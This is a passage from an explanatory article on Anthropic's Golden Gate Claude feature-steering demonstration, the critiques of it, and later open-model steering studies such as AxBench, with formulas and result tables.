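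He also gave the paper a score. Each result that appeared earned 1 minus its probability, and each missing one lost its probability:

$$(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) - (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = -0.74$$

He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. The shortfall is small. His ten probabilities add up to 3.74, so he should have expected three or four of the results, and the paper reported three. If the predictions were independent, there was about a one-in-three chance, by his figures, that none of the last seven would appear. The score adds little to his criticism, which depends on what the missing experiments would have shown.

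Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but argued that they didn't show SAEs to be useful for finding and fixing faults. An engineer normally starts with a fault and needs a tool to fix it, whereas Anthropic had started with features that looked interpretable and shown what happened when it changed them. He wanted researchers to choose a list of edits in advance, make them with an SAE, and compare the results with those of other methods. He conceded in the comments that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs so much computing power before anyone can make the first edit.

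His other complaints were about presentation. He thought broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" oversold the results. He objected that the paper left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which part of a network seems to stand for a simple concept but turns out not to. He also objected that Anthropic didn't submit its research to peer review. He had begun to wonder whether practical safety work explained the programme less well than "safety washing", or using the language of safety to improve a company's reputation.

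### Replies to the sceptics

Anthropic had conceded part of this in the paper, writing that it hadn't rigorously evaluated its features against other steering methods and had used steering mainly to check whether features had the expected effects. Other teams later made such comparisons. Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard. Anthropic had asked whether the technique worked on a large model and what it could do, while Casper was asking whether it beat the alternatives. A commenter on *EIS XIII* added that independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper said were missing, but couldn't test the method at Anthropic's scale.

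These replies justify publishing the paper when Anthropic did, but they don't provide the evidence of usefulness that Anthropic would need to support its larger claim that the work could make models safer.

Mowshowitz expected most of the missing results within a year. A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, set a deadline of 26 May 2025 and required a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no". This is evidence against Mowshowitz's forecast but doesn't refute it. Three of the ten were already done, so a "yes" required five of the other seven, while his "most" required only four.

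Mowshowitz partly agreed with Casper about the selection of features. Three of the four features that the paper presents first concern physical things (the bridge, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure), and the fourth, brain science, is also a clear-cut topic. A landmark is an especially easy case because it has a distinctive name and a reader can tell at once whether an answer is about it. It would take longer to judge whether a model had become slightly more deceptive.

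One of the paper's authors assured Mowshowitz that the team hadn't cherry-picked, and he counted the team's publication of 3,000 random features as evidence of this. Random features help readers judge how many features make sense, but they don't show how often clamping one produces the expected behaviour. The best answer to the complaint about landmarks is that the team also steered more abstract features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticised the way Anthropic named its features but singled out the feature for bugs in code for praise.

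Two weeks later, OpenAI published 16 million features from its GPT-4 model, with a tool for browsing some of them. Willison found one that looked very different from the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. He picked it because it was odd, so it is no more typical than the feature Anthropic chose for its demonstration.

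The charge of overselling led to an argument about responsibility. Casper blamed the way Anthropic promoted its research for a viral post declaring that the hard problem of interpretability had been solved, and for a statement to Britain's House of Lords in which the venture-capital firm a16z wrote that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that a16z had told a "bald faced" lie and that Anthropic hadn't misled it. Casper accepted that Olah's team was good at listing what remained to be done, but thought its broad claims still contributed to such misconceptions. Both examples concern Anthropic's earlier work (the viral post dates from October 2023), so neither shows that Golden Gate Claude misled anyone.

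### Steering and explanation

The objection that changing behaviour isn't the same as explaining it applies even more to the public model than to the paper. Explaining an answer would require tracing how Sonnet gets from a question to its active features, and from those features to its words. The clamp sets one feature directly, bypassing the process that normally determines whether it is active. Most of what happens in later layers also remains unexplained. The researchers made a similar point when they listed among their limitations that extracting features isn't enough to understand a model's mechanisms.

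Nanda thought much of the argument came from a misunderstanding. As Mowshowitz quotes him, the paper aimed to understand SAEs and show that they work at scale, but a lot of the excitement came from people who had never seen steering before and thought that making a model obsessed with a bridge was new. Critics who dismissed the paper as "steering with extra steps" were responding to that excitement. Nanda credited Anthropic with steering the largest model he had seen steered and with some imaginative features, but considered this "a difference in degree not kind".

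John Pressman, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, defended the extra steps. A researcher who makes a steering vector (a direction for changing behaviour) usually chooses the concept first. The experiment can show that the model responds to that concept, but not whether the model would use the same concept on its own. Nobody chooses the concepts for an SAE, so its results give some indication of what the model has learned. Pressman thought this was potentially more important than control.

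If Pressman is right, Golden Gate Claude left out the most valuable part of the research. Users saw the effect of one feature that Anthropic had already found, named and turned up. The chatbot might have behaved much the same if the researchers had chosen the bridge in advance and found its direction by a simpler method.

### A character people missed

Willison called the public model "absurdly fun and weird" on 24 May and ended his update about its disappearance with "We'll miss you, Golden Gate Claude." The X user roon wanted future AI systems to resemble it, and wrote that they should have strange obsessions, be extremely competent and "never try to be human". Another user, Jonathan Mannhart, found it motivating to talk to something so excited about its subject and thought a version with an adjustable topic could help people learn.

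Amodei's impression was the opposite of roon's. In a later 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said the intervention had somehow made the model seem "more human than any other version". He explained that it had a strong personality and obsessive interests, and that everyone can think of a person like that. Fridman heard "a sadness" in its focus on the bridge and thought people had quickly fallen in love with the model.

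An ordinary chatbot changes subject when the user does, so one that keeps returning to the same subject can easily seem to have a character. Both roon and Amodei may have been responding to this. Their reactions are good evidence only of how the replies affected people.

The unease about the model itself was mild. Mowshowitz mentions that some people, whom he doesn't name, found it "a little disturbing to tie Claude up in knots like this." The blog post by UCSF Neuro AI Lab explicitly compared the model's behaviour to illness. Its author collected replies from Golden Gate Claude, some from the author's own chats and some from X, and presented them to Claude 3 Opus as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient. Opus noted fluent grammar, invented beliefs and perseveration (the inability to leave a topic that is no longer relevant). It suggested two possible diagnoses, both forms of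 dementia that affect behaviour or language.

Perseveration is a good description of how the replies read. We can learn very little from the diagnosis, because the author had told Opus that the patient had dementia and had chosen which replies to include. Opus also listed the patient's belief that it was the bridge as a lack of insight into its identity, but in the longer conversation that riceissa saved, Golden Gate Claude twice answered that it was Claude.

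The UCSF Neuro AI Lab was more worried about who might use the technique, and imagined a company steering its model in favour of a politician. Golden Gate Claude was harmless in this respect because its bias was obvious, but a slight political bias would be much harder to notice. Ordinary users can't clamp features, so the concern applies mainly to companies that run models and to anyone using a model with public weights.

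### Later references

By 2025 the bridge had become a standard way to explain what a feature is. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* used it to introduce Anthropic's next round of interpretability research, describing a model that kept inserting the bridge into its answers until the researchers reversed their boost to the feature. The article presents this as part of the earlier research and does not distinguish the laboratory experiment from the day of public access. Frazier, Batson and Patja (2025) discussed the same two rounds of research together in a May podcast for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

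Willison remained fond of the demonstration. In March 2025 he introduced Anthropic's new papers as a follow-up to the research behind "the delightful Golden Gate Claude". In October 2025, Anthropic reported that it could turn a smiling face into a frown by steering features while Claude drew the face in code. Willison wanted to see how turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature would change the drawings. Anthropic used the bridge again in its sentence-copying experiment of July 2026.

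## Later experiments that repeat or test the demonstration

Other researchers lack access to Claude 3 Sonnet's weights, so they have amplified features in smaller open models. Their studies address some questions that the 2024 evidence left open, such as how often steering works and whether a plain prompt would be equally effective.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't rigorously compared their features with other steering methods. In one small comparison, they tested directions derived from a few texts, which take less work to find, and these worked in only two of seven cases. They also looked at the texts that best matched each direction, as they had done for features, but couldn't interpret any of the directions this way. They concluded only that SAE features may be easier to interpret and better for steering when there are few examples to work from, and left open whether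 this advantage would matter in practice.

### Features turned up in open models

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used Anthropic's clamping procedure on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They print several randomly picked answers, generated at strengths chosen to make the effect visible. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, it correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir" and then warned the user about excessive drinking. With an ornithology feature turned up, it wrote a history of Walt Disney in which he starts life as a plain, "mousey-looking bird" and grows up among finches and sparrows in Argentina.

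These answers vary in much the same way as Golden Gate Claude's. In the drinking advice, the model completes the task and adds its topic, as in the suggestion to spend ten dollars on the bridge toll. The guide to Beijing is more like the pretzel recipe, where the topic replaced what the user had asked for. The Disney biography changes what its subject is, which loosely resembles Sonnet's claim to be the bridge, though Gemma didn't claim to be a bird itself.

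Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report how often an amplified feature's vocabulary appears in a model's answers, a rate that Anthropic never published. They amplified a feature associated with encyclopedic writing about what AI can do in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. Between 50 and 80 per cent of the answers contained words from the feature's vocabulary, such as "brain", "intelligence" and "consciousness". Most of the answers were still fluent, with 83 per cent passing a check for repeated phrases and lack of variety.

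This looks like the bridge effect in a model that anyone can download. But Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer the same Llama model well when they tried their own method with a different set of SAEs.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that compares ways of making a model talk about a given concept. A diagram of the method uses the Golden Gate Bridge as its example, but the test covers 500 concepts for each layer studied. The concepts came from a public list of feature descriptions written by language models. The paper tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter assistant versions of Google's Gemma 2.

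For each concept, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with it. They steered the model towards the concept as it wrote up to 128 tokens, and tried 14 strengths. Five of the instructions served to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result, so a method couldn't get a good score by fitting the strength to the test questions. GPT-4o-mini then marked each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales:

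- concept: how well the answer includes the concept
- instruction: how well it relates to what the user asked
- fluency: how well it reads

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any mark is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen scored their examples in the same way, and the "Bonsoir" answer got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency:

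$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}+1} = 1.5$$

The guide to Beijing also got 2 for concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0. On this scale, a model that is obsessed with a bridge succeeds only if it also addresses the request. The pretzel recipe might score 1.5 or 0, depending on whether the judge accepted chocolate-covered bricks as an attempt at pretzels.

These are the average scores for the main methods, taking the mean of the two layers tested in each model:

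| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tells the model to bring up the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE, adding | Adds a fixed amount of the feature's direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |
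| SAE, clamping | Holds the feature at a fixed value | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An answer that scores above zero on all three scales gets at least 1 overall, so an average of 0.17 means that at most 17 per cent of the answers did this. With prompting on the larger model, more than half must have done so.

The winning prompt was close to a description of Golden Gate Claude. Wu and colleagues had a language model write it for each concept, with instructions that the responses should mention the concept even when it didn't answer the question or seemed out of place. On these models, a system prompt would therefore have been a better way to make a chatbot obsessed with a bridge. Jørgensen and Hansen call this comparison somewhat unfair, because companies train such models to follow instructions. The comparison also doesn't address the purpose of the public demonstration, in which Anthropic wanted to show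 that it had found a representation of the bridge inside the model. But the result weakens the case for turning up a feature as a practical way to control what a model talks about.

Difference-in-means is essentially the method that mostly failed in Anthropic's 2024 comparison, but Wu and colleagues gave it 72 texts with each concept and 72 without, instead of a handful. With that many examples, it beat SAE features on about 60 per cent of concepts. The texts for one concept cost less than a cent to generate, so needing examples isn't much of an obstacle once someone knows which concept they want. An SAE still has the advantage that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

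AxBench still differs greatly from the bridge experiment. Wu and colleagues took their features from a list without checking that each had a clear effect, whereas Anthropic had millions to choose from and showed the public one that worked. The Gemma SAEs had about 16,000 or 131,000 features, compared with 34 million in the SAE that contained the bridge feature. Even Anthropic's 1-million-feature SAE had a feature that grouped the bridge with the Eiffel Tower, so a much smaller SAE might not separate landmarks at all. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that many descriptions on the list are more about particular words than broader ideas, and that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

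### Adding or clamping

In the main AxBench results, Wu and colleagues steered with SAEs by adding a fixed amount of the feature's direction. They tested clamping separately because Anthropic uses it. Clamping scored lower than adding in every setting, with 38 per cent of adding's score on Gemma-2-2B and 74 per cent on the larger Gemma-2-9B. At the later of the two layers in Gemma-2-9B, clamping won 49 per cent of comparisons with adding.

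This is puzzling because the two methods should do nearly the same thing at high strengths. Wu and colleagues also noticed that clamping to low values affected the answers in much the same way as clamping to high ones, which they call an odd trend.

The formula printed in AxBench may explain this result. Anthropic's encoder replaces negative values with zero, so the clamp treats an inactive feature as zero when it calculates how much to add. The AxBench formula omits that step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has a maximum of 5 and the encoder gives a raw value of −30 on unrelated text. Anthropic's clamp at 1× would add 5 to the activations, but the AxBench formula would add 35. The omission may only be shorthand in the paper, but if the code also left out the step, even the lowest settings would have greatly changed the activations on many tokens.

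The smaller model was also at a disadvantage because its SAEs came from the base version of Gemma-2-2B, while the test used the assistant version. Adding a direction needs only the decoder, but clamping also needs the encoder to read the feature's current value, so the mismatch could hurt clamping more. Neither explanation has been tested. In any case, AxBench gives little reason to think that Golden Gate Claude would have behaved differently if Anthropic had added the bridge direction instead of clamping the feature.

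### Replies that choose better features

Wu and colleagues partly checked whether AxBench had tested the wrong features. They used their labelled texts to find, for each concept, the feature that best distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it. The chance that a feature ranked a text with the concept above one without it rose from about 70 to 92 per cent, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing a feature that detects a concept better may apparently not make it any better at producing that concept.

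Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right features. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the three researchers gave each feature an input score and an output score and found that features rarely score high on both. They changed the method to select features by how they affect what the model writes. Someone who picks a feature only by reading the texts that activate it could easily end up with one that does little when turned up.

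Jørgensen and Hansen changed how features get their labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active. If a feature was active on a large share of the posts with a given tag, and on few others, they labeled it with that tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that scored low on Arad and colleagues' measure of output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

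The resulting features did far better than the ones in AxBench. On several forums, their average score on Gemma-2-9B was about the same as that of LoRA, which had scored about 0.6 in AxBench, compared with 0.17 for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their public descriptions and got results largely consistent with the low AxBench scores. The improvement therefore came from the choice of features and labels rather than a general difference in how they ran the test. They adjusted their settings on one layer and seven of the forums, then checked the method on another layer and the remaining forums.

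Jørgensen and Hansen found that the output score mattered less than Arad and colleagues' argument would suggest. Performance dropped only modestly when they left it out, and they were surprised that features chosen just for matching a tag had such a strong effect. This is hard to reconcile with the failed selection in AxBench. The forum tags are simpler than many of the concepts on the public list, and keeping only the 50 best matches is a strict filter, so the two studies may have selected from quite different kinds of features.

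Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept in AxBench. The new paper also presents this practice as a change from AxBench, which it describes as using a single value for all features. The new study used 20 instructions per feature instead of ten, which should make the choice more reliable, but this is a smaller difference than the paper implies.

The reply's full title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They did outperform difference in means, but prompting was still better. On the concept mark alone, feature steering did nearly as well as prompting, so the remaining gap presumably comes mostly from worse fluency or answers that stray from the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than in products. One user of Golden Gate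 Claude similarly complained that the clamp broke the model too much.

The judge may also have undercounted successes. With the "cavalry" feature turned up, Gemma explained the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" by discussing a hungry horse. The judge gave this answer 0 for concept, and did the same for the biography of Disney as a bird. Such errors would lower every method's scores, though perhaps not equally.

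Of the studies so far, this one is the most like Anthropic's in its choice of features. The tags are recognisable topics, and the researchers kept only the strongest matches, much as Anthropic picked a famous landmark. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of well-chosen features than of typical ones. However, the study used Gemma-2-9B rather than Sonnet, and its SAEs had only about ten active features per token, compared with up to 300 in Sonnet's.

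### What a feature responds to and what it causes

Anthropic labeled the bridge feature based on texts that activated it, and the steering experiment seemed to confirm the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that steering a feature at one strength isn't enough to confirm a label, because different strengths can produce different kinds of effects. They tested this by adding varying amounts of a feature's direction to the activations of three small open models.

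One feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If it simply caused disclaimers, turning it up should have produced more of them. The researchers asked eight questions about the model's identity, 12 times each, at five settings:

| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
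| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning the feature down removed disclaimers, as expected, but turning it up also removed them. At +500, the model often wrote like a philosopher instead. When asked whether it was sentient, it replied that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Nothing in the feature's label, which was based on the texts that activated it, suggested this effect.

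The Qwen example is messy because only 12 of the 96 answers at that setting avoided repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B is a clearer example. When the researchers turned it down by 200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97 to 61 per cent. The model also spoke as "we" in all 36 answers, compared with 6 per cent normally, and the answers were about as fluent as usual.

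Sonnet's claim to be the bridge may be a change of this sort. A milder clamp might only have made it talk about bridges. Anthropic could have tested this by asking Sonnet about its physical form at a range of multipliers and recording where it went from mentioning the bridge to claiming to be it.

It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 features in Qwen most closely tied to its style on introspective questions, and found no other switch that left the answers coherent. They don't conclude that switches are rare, because Qwen's answers were already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style. One of the 50, labelled "humans creating art", behaved much as expected from its label. The share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0 to nearly 99 per cent as they turned the feature up, then dropped slightly at the highest setting.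 All of these features concern a manner of speaking, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge feature concerns an object, and the models are presumably much smaller than Sonnet.

### Several features at once

Anthropic suspected that the bridge clamp had to be so strong because it changed only one feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen came close to testing this in Qwen, with three features for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. They asked for the soup recipe, the engine explanation and the tyre instructions, and counted how many answers contained philosophical vocabulary:

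| What they turned up | Amount added | Answers with philosophical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature alone | 500 | 0 of 45 |
| All three features | 500 each | 32 of 36 |
| Philosophy feature alone | 1000 | 25 of 45 |

Turning up the philosophy feature alone by 500 had no visible effect, while turning up all three features by 500 each affected 89 per cent of answers. The combined push was larger, however. The three directions are close to right angles, so it had a length of about 955. Turning up the philosophy feature alone by 1000, a push of nearly the same size, affected 56 per cent of answers, so the group was still 1.6 times as effective.

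This partly supports Anthropic's suspicion. Several related features used together can each be weaker than a single feature used alone, but much of the benefit comes from the larger total push. The answers in both of the stronger settings had also lost most of their variety, so the experiment mainly shows that philosophical words appeared in Qwen's recipes, not that it wrote good recipes with a philosophical theme.

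Steering Gemma-2-2B with a group of three features produced a recipe for "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". Nobody at Anthropic or among its users seems to have reported output this garbled from the bridge feature. By the researchers' standard test for repetition, 58 per cent of Gemma's answers to the three practical requests broke down under this group of features, compared with 1.7 per cent under random directions of the same total strength.

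That last comparison helps address a doubt about the original demonstration, that any sufficiently large disturbance would make a model behave strangely. In Qwen, the researchers tried 50 random directions at a strength of 1000. Among 40 soup recipes they examined more closely, 31 still mentioned tomatoes or olive oil and had a normal structure. The random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third, but they did not all push the model towards one subject, as the bridge feature did.

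### What strong steering costs

Later in 2024, Anthropic looked at the side effects of steering in *Evaluating feature steering*, a study of social bias by Esin Durmus and colleagues. As Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen summarise it, the study found a "sweet spot" of steering strengths, outside which the model's abilities declined. It also found that steering affected topics other than the intended one, and that some features had effects that didn't match the contexts that activated them.

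Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering lowered the score for following the instruction with every steering method in AxBench. At the earlier layers, the score for expressing the concept rose at first, then fell when steering became too strong. At the later layers, it generally kept rising. Anthropic steered Sonnet at its middle layer, and it isn't obvious which pattern would apply there.

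Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's figures allow a rough comparison between models. Dividing the length of the push by the typical length of the model's activations shows how large the disturbance was. They measured its effect by dividing the number of different words in an answer by the total number of words, and comparing the result with unsteered answers to the same questions:

| Model and feature | Push relative to activations | Variety of words relative to normal |
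|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, AI disclaimers (down) | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AI capabilities (up) | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AI disclaimers (up) | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B, AI disclaimers (up) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, AI disclaimers (down) | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, philosophy of mind (up) | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Gemma and Llama performed well when the push was just over a quarter of the typical activation length. Qwen already had problems at about a third, and both Gemma and Qwen performed badly at a half or more. These ratios are approximate because the typical lengths were measured on the prompts. Qwen's activations are roughly half as long while it writes its answer, so the same push is relatively larger there, which may be part of the reason it did worse.

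The researchers also found that common automatic checks, which look for very short answers and for words repeated many times in a row, miss much of this damage. In the Qwen example at 0.32, the checks flagged none of the 96 answers, although most repeated whole phrases. A company that relied on such checks to choose a safe strength could set it much too high.

It would be useful to know where the bridge clamp falls on this scale. Sonnet's rescaled activations have a typical length of about $\sqrt{D}$, where *D* is the number of dimensions. If *m* is the bridge feature's maximum activation, a 10× clamp on a text that doesn't mention the bridge gives a push of roughly

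$$\frac{10\,m}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Anthropic keeps the model's size secret, so outsiders can't work this out. The multiplier alone is a poor measure of the push's length, because two features at 10× can have very different maximum activations.

The saved replies are rough evidence that the public model was probably not in the range where the small models became incoherent. The pretzel recipe is absurd, but its sentences are mostly grammatical and it doesn't get stuck on a phrase. A proper measurement would compare the variety of words in Golden Gate Claude's replies with the variety in ordinary Sonnet's answers to the same questions, but no such paired answers seem to exist.
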